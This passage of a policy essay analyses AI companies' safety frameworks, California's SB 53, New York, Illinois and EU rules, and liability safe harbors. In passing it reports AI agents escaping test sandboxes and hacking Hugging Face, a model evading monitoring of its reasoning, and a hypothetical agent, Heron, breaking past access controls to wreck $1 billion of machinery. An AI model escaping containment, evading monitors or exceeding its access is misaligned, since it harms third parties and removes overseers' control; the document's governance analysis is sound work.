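Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to popularise if-then commitments, was working at Anthropic by the time it dropped its most important one. He defended the rewrite on the day of its release in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*. He argued, among other things, that the old rules put pressure on the people who evaluated the models. If a company must stop when it finds that a model is dangerous, everyone involved knows the consequences of that finding. Test results are often ambiguous, so evaluators can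 conclude that the model has not quite crossed the threshold. A strict rule can therefore make a company less honest about its own models. A Risk Report carries no automatic penalty, which should make it easier to admit a danger.

The decisions of 2025 and 2026 fit this argument fairly well. Anthropic treated Opus 4 as possibly dangerous when it already had the required safeguards, and OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating after it had prepared its case for continuing. In the Codex dispute, OpenAI did not have adequate safeguards ready and concluded that the requirement did not apply. Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold only after the declaration had come to require little of it. None of these cases proves that anyone distorted a result, but they suggest that companies admit a crossing more easily when they can manage the consequences. Removing the consequences would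 relieve the pressure, but a company could also let people with no stake in the result decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

Karnofsky also holds that a pause by one company achieves little. The reason, according to Anthropic's policy, is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. In November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he wanted the industry to slow down.

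This reasoning is weaker for a short pause than for an indefinite one, which the old policy might have required if Anthropic could not build its highest safeguards. Lotz reported that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model in research on stronger ones. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Nine months after it stopped promising to delay unilaterally, Anthropic evidently thought that doing so was worthwhile.

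The argument also leaves out dangers from the company's own models. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, its pauses gave it time to repair its systems, regardless of what its rivals were doing. A developer that stops because its weights are easy to steal prevents that theft, even if its rivals continue.

Critics of the rewrite replied, with good grounds, that Anthropic's staff had presented the policy as binding. In 2023, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the first version, defended such policies in *RSPs are pauses done right*, a title that would lead a reader to expect a pause. A year later, Anthropic said it was still "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, in an announcement reproduced in the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*.

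Karnofsky answered that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that it had "been easy to get the impression" that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", or committing itself irrevocably. He is right that the policy's amendment rules allowed changes. But the critics are right that the promise was valuable to outsiders because they believed Anthropic would keep it even when doing so put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic also gained from its reputation for such practices. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for, although he does not name this policy as an example.

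*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, cautiously sides with Anthropic. It concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make a commitment it will not follow. GovAI welcomes the roadmap and the Risk Reports for improving transparency, but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. Its main worry is that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering enough in return.

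GovAI's preference for honesty is reasonable, but Anthropic could have been honest without giving up the commitment. It could have adopted the emergency exception from METR's 2023 proposal, which requires a company that continues to admit that its work is no longer safe. Anthropic kept part of this design. It must acknowledge serious risks in its reports and get special approval when it relies on its rivals' conduct to justify going ahead. But it gave up the presumption that it would stop unless it could justify continuing.

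## Laws that require a company to follow its own framework

A California law that requires large AI developers to follow their own frameworks had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026. The law did not prevent the withdrawal because the promise was in a policy that Anthropic had kept separate from the document it wrote for the law. New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted similar laws, under which the company writes most of the requirements and a public authority can punish it for breaking them. How much such a law constrains a company therefore depends on what the company chooses to put in the document the law covers.

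### How SB 53 turns a promise into a duty

Few of the many state AI bills address catastrophic risks, and California's SB 53 was the first of those few to become law, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. These are risks that a single incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

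Because of the words "comply with", the Attorney General can now sue a company that skips a promised test for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Suppose the company that built Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, writes that it "will" run an uplift trial before every release, and then sells Heron without one. It has broken the law even if Heron never harms anyone. It would not have broken the law if it had written that it "may" run such a trial.

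The statute lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including how the company sets its thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so it could probably satisfy the clause on outside assessors by saying that it seldom uses any. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing, noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks.

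A company must review its framework every year and may change it at any time. If the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Nothing forbids a change that weakens the framework. The wording seems to let a company relax a rule and release a model under the relaxed rule before publishing the change. The company would still have to publish a transparency report on the day of the release, summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took under its framework, so an attentive reader might notice an omission.

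Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. SB 53 gives injured people no new rights, though they keep the rights they have under other laws. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents can tell the Attorney General that their company has broken the law, which includes breaking its own framework, and SB 53 lets them sue if the company retaliates. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing without the report. This protection is important because outsiders rarely learn that a company has skipped an internal test.

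### What legislators removed from the bill

SB 53 was stricter in the summer of 2025. Its supporters included Anthropic, while several business groups opposed it or demanded changes. Legislators narrowed the bill to address the opponents' concerns, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed what they changed.

| Subject | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
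| False or misleading statements | No exemption for good faith | Exempt if made in good faith and reasonable |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for a state office |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Critical safety incidents | Some categories did not require actual harm | Those categories require actual harm |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees |
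| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |

The secrecy about internal use may matter more than the lower penalty, though the penalty is the easiest of these cuts to measure. OpenAI's worst accidents of 2026 happened in its own test and training systems. A company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so nobody outside government can compare them with what the company tells the public.

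The good-faith exemption covers what a company says about its conduct, not the conduct itself. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, a sincere and reasonable misreading of the framework could excuse OpenAI for stating that it had complied, but would not excuse a failure to comply. However, a court might accept OpenAI's reading of the ambiguous rule and find that it had complied.

Without the audits, the state had no regular means of finding violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The paper also quoted Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

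*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie report from November 2026, takes a more favorable view. It describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check the companies' claims. Its main argument for this approach is that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early or leave the public exposed if they wait, and a law that produces evidence about AI risks can help them write better rules later. The report also treats some basic questions as still open, such as how detailed a framework has to be, and California could settle these as it implements the law.

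The text of SB 53 supports critics who doubt that California can verify what companies claim. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and reviews incident reports, but the law gives it no power to inspect a laboratory or repeat a test. Ziosi and colleagues accept that the state needs stronger evaluation capacity and enough information about serious incidents. Their report has close ties to both industry and the state, because one of its thirteen writers later joined Anthropic and another joined the Office of Emergency Services.

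### New York, Illinois and the European Union

CSIS compared SB 53 with eight other bills, laws and voluntary schemes, and found that all nine include duties to implement a framework, publish at least a redacted or summarised version, assess a model's risks and reduce them. They differ mainly in what a framework must contain and what happens to a company that ignores it.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California generally allows 15 days, but it lacks California's protection for whistleblowers. An early version of the bill required outside evaluation. After fierce opposition, legislators instead required companies to disclose whether they had used outside evaluators, as California does. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first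 violation and $3 million for later ones, and private parties cannot sue under the act.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. CSIS groups it with the other two as a light-touch law, with similar duties to publish and implement a framework, but it also requires outside audits.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A company can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter commits signatories to write and implement a framework. A company that does not sign must show compliance another way. CSIS found that the European rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any American state law.

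The Code also prescribes more of a framework's content than SB 53 does. METR (2025) published a template for companies that draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter. It covers risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, and an estimate of when its models will reach higher tiers. California does not require such forecasts. But the company still decides where each tier begins and how much risk it will accept, so a European framework can include everything the Code requires and still be lenient.

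The public may see less of a framework in Europe than in California, because the Code lets companies publish a summary while the full version goes to the European Commission's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act gives injured individuals no claim for damages, though businesses that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office.

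### One document for the law and one for the company

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It did so in its new Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. The framework sorts models into tiers for these risks and describes Anthropic's safeguards and how it protects model weights and responds to incidents.

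Anthropic said it would use this document to comply with SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The policy would set out what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. The July 2026 version still opens by describing the policy as Anthropic's "voluntary framework".

In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly" as models improved or competition grew. Two months later, it openly gave up its pause commitment and explained why, but it would have faced no penalty under the duty to follow its compliance framework even if it had not explained itself. GovAI pointed out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. The promises it withdrew concerned stronger models it had not yet built.

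Anthropic wrote in its endorsement of SB 53 that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other companies already followed. A law of that kind can stop a company from weakening its practices and can bring companies that are behind up to the common level, but it gives the leading companies little reason to do anything new.

OpenAI published a compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. The company designates this document as its framework under California law and as the public summary of its framework under the European Code. OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework alongside it.

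| | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Meets legal requirements | Sets OpenAI's own approach, including practices beyond the law |
| Risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Three tiers, except for manipulation | High and Critical |
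| Halt to development | No explicit rule | At Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | No competitor clause | Competitor clause |

OpenAI's legal document covers more risks than its Preparedness Framework. Because of the European rules, it includes manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the framework in 2025. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", defines no tiers for it and prefers monitoring use after release to testing models beforehand.

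OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework attaches firmer consequences to a dangerous finding than its legal document does. Under the legal document, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable until further measures "sufficiently minimize" that risk, a phrase also used in the Preparedness Framework. It allows a model with acceptable risk to be approved for further development and internal use, but does not say that work must stop on a model whose risk is unacceptable. The legal document is stricter on paper about competitors because it contains no competitor clause, but its flexible standard would leave room to relax safeguards anyway.

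OpenAI says it keeps two documents because the Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science and follow the company's changing practice, so it may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power. Another argument for a separate voluntary policy is that it lets safety staff set goals beyond what the law requires. If every ambitious promise exposed a company to a lawsuit, its lawyers would remove them.

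The drawback is that the stronger promises are harder to enforce. In February 2026, the Midas Project could argue that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by breaking its Preparedness Framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. Since May, OpenAI has named another document as the one that counts under SB 53, and that document does not include the disputed rule about misalignment safeguards. If OpenAI broke that rule today, it could reply that it had departed only from a voluntary policy.

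Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the framework required by law might not fully shield that policy from legal enforcement. OpenAI writes that its two documents "together describe" its practices, and its legal framework refers readers to an appendix of the voluntary Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on deployment. A court could treat that appendix as part of the legal framework. SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. A company can revise its voluntary policy freely, but it may break the law if it knowingly misdescribes what it does under that policy.

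In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal scheme that would go further than SB 53. Developers would have to show how they had reduced a defined set of risks and would answer to a government agency "with the authority to act on the results".

### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI's new document was first challenged publicly within four months. On 14 September 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. The company had published no risk tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, for GPT-5.6 itself in July or for GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards had no sections that matched the four risk categories and did not mention the tiers. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said of companies that write such documents, "It's totally up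 to them to choose what the rules are", but argued that they then had to follow those rules.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how the company's practices align with specific legal requirements. It had published evaluations of the models under the Preparedness Framework, including Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity.

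The wording of the Frontier Governance Framework gives OpenAI a partial defence. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it does not list safeguards for each tier. Forlini describes a stronger commitment, to give each new model a tier in all four categories and to apply different safeguards at each tier. OpenAI also could not have assigned a tier for manipulation, because it has not defined any.

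For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the omission mostly concerns labels. Tier 3 for cyberattacks is defined almost the same way as Critical, and Tier 2 for biological weapons almost the same way as High, so a reader who knows both documents can translate one rating into the other.

The Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating for loss of control. OpenAI defines Tier 2 for this risk as a model that does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several detection methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. The evasion of monitors described in Astra's system card is relevant to the second condition, but OpenAI did not say whether it put the model in Tier 2.

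Two other passages in the framework make the omission hard to defend. OpenAI writes, without qualification, that it reviews the tiers "for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether to accept a remaining risk. It also writes that it documents its assessment results in the reports that SB 53 requires, and the statute requires those reports to summarise the results. If OpenAI reviewed the tiers for loss of control, it should have published at least a summary of what it found. If it did not review them, it needs to explain why a review was not appropriate or practicable for a model that it had described as harder to monitor than its predecessor.

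The charge is therefore fairly strong for loss of control and weak for the other three categories. OpenAI can still point out that it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and that it published the test results, though without drawing a conclusion from them. If a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

### The Hugging Face attack and the limits of the laws

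California officials concluded that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily.

The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. The second is loss of control over a model with the same result. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning the sort of disaster that kills or injures dozens of people or destroys $1 billion in property. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

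An argument for reporting the attack would have to rely on that last category. OpenAI's agents got around its controls during a test of hacking skill, which was not designed to find out whether they would deceive the company. But an agent that escapes through a security gap has not necessarily deceived anyone. The 2025 amendments had ruled out other arguments for reporting by limiting some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

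A company can breach its framework in an incident that it isn't required to report. OpenAI's compliance document, published two months before the attack, states that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolation with limited access to outside networks. The agents reached the open internet anyway. The quoted sentence would be a weak basis for a lawsuit because it describes a control without guaranteeing that it will work, and it appears in a list of protections against disloyal staff. A more specific commitment would have been easier for the Attorney General to enforce.

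According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), OpenAI asked California on 21 August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Eighteen days earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such attacks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, also linked the request to the attack.

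Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the proposal because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers. He also found it "a little funny" that OpenAI spoke of supporting SB 53, which it had backed only after Newsom signed it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted his earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety tests before the release of some models. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

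California's Attorney General also began to use powers that do not depend on SB 53's reporting rules. In September, the office subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The state then sued OpenAI on 16 November (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The suit is based on laws other than SB 53, so the duty to follow a framework has not yet been publicly tested in court.

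The European Commission may test its own rules sooner. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Commission can't regulate such tests because the AI Act exempts research. If they are right, the Act would have the same gap as California's law, despite its broader rules and larger fines, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

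## Safety documents as a defence against liability

Penalties under SB 53 and similar laws go to the state. A person injured by a model must sue under general law, and the company may then want to show the court its framework. How much that helps the company depends on the legal basis of the claim.

Under a safe harbor, a company that meets the conditions avoids liability even if it was careless. Without one, its framework and test records are only evidence of reasonable care, which a judge or jury may not believe. If most developers adopt similar frameworks, courts may also eventually treat their contents as normal practice, and a company that followed that practice would look careful.

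### What custom proves in a negligence case

A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a runaway barge. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

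B < P × L

Suppose a $5 million fix would remove a 1% chance that Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, causes $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million, twice the cost of the fix, so leaving it out is negligent. In a real case, the lawyers would dispute the 1% figure, because the record of AI accidents is too short to calculate it from.

When the odds are this uncertain, defendants often argue that they followed common practice. Hand had already limited that argument in a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast in 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so their masters missed the forecasts. Tug owners did not generally supply radios, but Hand held the tugs' owner responsible because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans,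 Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the decision rested on the cost of a radio compared with the value of the lost cargo.

American courts still follow this rule. Following custom is evidence of due care, and departing from it is evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive. Medicine is the main exception, because courts have traditionally let doctors' customary practice define the standard of care.

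Courts have less reason to defer to the customs of AI developers than to those of doctors. AI developers have no licensing body, there are few of them, and they write their frameworks knowing that a court may read them. It is also unclear how much custom exists. Most frameworks set capability thresholds but differ on how to test for them, so a court might find that testing for dangerous abilities is customary but that no particular method is. A plaintiff could also look for a cheap precaution that one or two companies take and the rest do not, like the radios missing from the tugboats in *The T.J. Hooper*. The SaferAI study suggests that there are many such precautions, because companies could have raised their scores a great deal by copying one another.

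Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), "already carry legal force" because courts can use them to decide what was reasonable. A court may consider such a standard, but it may also decide that the standard required too little. Documents can still help a company that never goes to trial. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Decker and Rauhut, who worked with judges, lawyers and insurers and found that thorough governance records can significantly reduce a nuclear operator's liability exposure and improve its access to insurance.

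### What SB 3444 would have protected

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would have replaced this open-ended inquiry with a few conditions that a company could meet largely by publishing documents. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed it in February 2026. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, calls it "an initiative of OpenAI". The bill covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. Such a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report.

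A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled". The harm must also occur either because somebody creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or because the model, acting without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The text is therefore narrower than the shield for any harm of that size that Munis (2026) describes in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. If a criminal directed Heron throughout a $1 billion cyberattack, the company could not have used the safe harbor.

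Much of this definition matches the one in New York's RAISE Act as legislators first passed it in 2025. In Illinois, developers would not have to pay for many of the disasters that this version of the New York act required them to guard against.

The bill withheld protection only from developers who caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway, so a company that should have noticed a danger but did not would keep its protection. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that for highly dangerous activities the law typically ignores the defendant's state of mind. Courts have not settled whether developing frontier AI is that kind of activity. Even if it is not, negligence, the ordinary standard, is much easier for a victim to prove than recklessness.

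To qualify, a developer had to publish its protocol and to have "adhered to" it "prior to the release" of the model. The protocol must describe how the company will monitor a model after release, but a company that stopped monitoring the day after release would still have adhered to it before the release. The bill also deals poorly with accidents inside a laboratory. If an unreleased model broke out of a test and caused $1 billion of damage, there would be no release date by which to judge whether the company had met the conditions.

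The duty to adhere is also only as strict as the protocol. The protocol must contain a "high-level summary" of the company's tests, thresholds and mitigations. For each threshold, it needs only "an illustrative summary of the potential actions the developer may take". A company could write that it may delay a release, add filters or consult experts, do none of these things when a model crosses the threshold, and still comply. Reviewers give frameworks low marks for such vague verbs, but using them would not have put the company in breach of this duty.

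Both documents may contain "appropriate redactions" to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. The developer decides what is appropriate, and the bill does not require any official to read the full version. A developer can also skip both documents if it does not reasonably foresee any material difference between a new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. Google made a similar argument about its Deep Think update, saying that the tests of the underlying model still applied.

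The bill also offered shortcuts. A developer with a broadly similar protocol "shall be deemed to have complied" if it agrees to be bound by the safety requirements of the EU's code of practice, or if it signs an agreement that lets a federal agency study and evaluate its models and publish information about the ones already released. A developer using the federal route must certify to the state's Attorney General that it has such an agreement, but the agency does not have to find the models safe. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the European code in 2025 and had been under testing agreements with the federal government since 2024, so they would have gained the protection for doing little more than they already were. Compliance with another state's similar rules would also have counted, so a company could have used its compliance with California's SB 53, which gives no immunity, to obtain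 immunity in Illinois.

Read literally, the shortcut might even have protected a reckless developer, because the developer would be "deemed to have complied" with the same subsection that contains the exclusion for recklessness. Although the wording allows this reading, a court would probably have rejected it.

### A negligent release under two sets of rules

Suppose the company sells Heron as an agent that maintains industrial software. During testing, Heron twice got past access controls to finish a job. The logs recorded this, but nobody read them. Limiting Heron's access would have cost $5 million, and without that limit there was a 1% chance of a disaster. The company ran every test in its protocol, published its report and released the model. Six months later, while working unattended for one customer, Heron broke into other firms' control systems and wrecked $1 billion worth of machinery.

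Under SB 3444 the company would owe nothing. Breaking into a computer system is a crime that requires intent, no human was involved, and the damage reaches the threshold. The company was careless but did not knowingly run the risk. The owners of the machinery or their insurers would bear the whole loss, because the bill set up no fund to compensate them.

Under ordinary negligence law, the owners could sue for the full $1 billion. The company would present its framework and the tests it had run as evidence of care, and the owners would cite the unread logs and Hand's formula in response. The owners might still lose, because the company could argue that its customer gave Heron too much access or that nobody could have foreseen this kind of break-in. Businesses that lost only sales because a supplier's machines had stopped would face a further obstacle, since many states restrict negligence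 claims for purely financial loss.

Small changes to the facts would have changed the result under the bill.

| Change to the example | Under SB 3444 | Under ordinary negligence law |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The company owes nothing | The owners can recover if they prove negligence |
| The damage is $900 million | The safe harbor does not apply | The owners can recover if they prove negligence |
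| A criminal directs Heron's attack | The safe harbor does not apply | The owners can sue, but the company can blame the criminal |
| The company read the logs and ignored them | The company loses its protection if the owners prove recklessness | The owners can recover and may seek punitive damages |
| The company skipped a test in its protocol | The company loses its protection, unless it used a shortcut | The owners can recover if they prove negligence |

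The company would have been better off in court after a $1 billion accident than after a $900 million one. The safe harbor's effect before an accident may matter more. A company that expects to pay for the damage has a financial reason to spend $5 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million. If the safe harbor reduces its expected liability to zero, that reason disappears, although fear of scandal and its conscience remain.

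The protection would have had limits not stated in the text. Illinois cannot bar claims brought under federal law, and a disaster of this size would probably injure people in other states, who might be able to sue there under their own state's law.

### How the bill failed

OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444 in April 2026. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and asked for a federal framework (Tolomia, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, 2026). A spokesperson said such bills focus on reducing serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) called OpenAI's support a notable shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills.

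Niedermeyer's argument is a reason for uniform rules, but not for including immunity in them. California had already required safety documents without giving companies anything in return.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state governments, told Munis that transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". He overstated the bill's reach, since it did not protect companies from liability for ordinary harms or reckless conduct. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which required public safety plans and made developers liable for certain harms to children. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has helped legislators draft stricter liability bills, called OpenAI's approach "pretty indefensible" because companies would get near-total protection in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

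The Senate extended the committee deadline for SB 3444 three times, and on 22 May the bill went back to the Assignments Committee, where it had started (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The same month, the legislature passed SB 315, which both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) uses the term "safe harbor" for part of SB 315 too, but there it means only that a company can comply through an equivalent standard. OpenAI later disavowed the broader kind of protection, and its blueprint for a federal law rejects blanket safe harbors.

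### The case for rewarding precautions

A safe harbor could still be a good idea even if one bill was poorly designed. Ordinary liability is weakest for the disasters that frameworks address, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. If Heron could cause $500 billion of damage and its developer is worth $50 billion, the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer a reason to prevent only a tenth of the expected harm. A legal benefit that depends on precautions taken beforehand could encourage it to do more.

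Courts also judge precautions after an accident, when the danger looks obvious. In a 1995 study, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for extra flood protection. About three-quarters of those who considered the question in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. A majority of those who learned that a flood had happened judged the city negligent for not paying for the protection. A careful developer could therefore lose a lawsuit it deserved to win. Under a safe harbor with clear conditions, it would know in advance which precautions were enough.

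Other laws and bills also offer companies a defence against liability if they meet certain conditions. Since 2018 Ohio has given businesses a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if they can prove that they maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Somebody other than the defendant writes the standard, unlike under SB 3444. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have offered a defence to AI developers certified by private bodies under the state's supervision. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, proposed in Congress the same year, would protect developers from certain suits when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developers publish a model card and the model's design specifications. It is closer to SB 3444 because it rewards publication, though it requires more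 specific documents.

In the nuclear industry, by contrast, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps operators' liability for a radiation accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry, according to Kierans and colleagues. Operators run their plants under federal licences, and they must carry insurance and pay into a shared fund so that victims have money to claim. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a similar cap, with certification by a federal body, could encourage AI companies to document their safety work thoroughly. They acknowledge that a cap on liability does not reduce the possible damage.

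These schemes suggest that a safe harbor rewards real precautions only if it requires a company to do something costly that it would not otherwise do, and if someone else can check whether the company did it. SB 3444 met neither condition for the leading companies. Limiting the protection would also reduce the harm from badly chosen requirements. Connecticut, for instance, protects businesses with good cybersecurity programs from punitive damages after a breach but leaves them liable for the actual loss.

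OpenAI had earlier asked California to let developers use federal and international frameworks to comply with its rules, a request that did not concern lawsuits. Its head of global affairs made the request in an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by the blogger nomadsvagabonds, attacked the letter as regulatory arbitrage, meaning an attempt to choose the most convenient regulator. Recognising an equivalent standard is less objectionable than granting immunity, because it can save duplicate paperwork without taking anything from an injured person. SB 3444 combined recognition of equivalent standards with immunity.

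By the autumn of 2026 the political mood had turned against such protection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that a liability exemption "is what they are asking for" and urged Congress to refuse, according to *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026). That describes SB 3444 fairly well but is a poor description of the proposal then under discussion, in which Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies. Such a waiver would presumably protect the companies from competition law, not from claims by accident victims. A week later, Bessent said OpenAI's management was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026).

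Some members of Congress want to make lawsuits easier. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by senators of both parties for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models.

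### When courts trust procedures on paper

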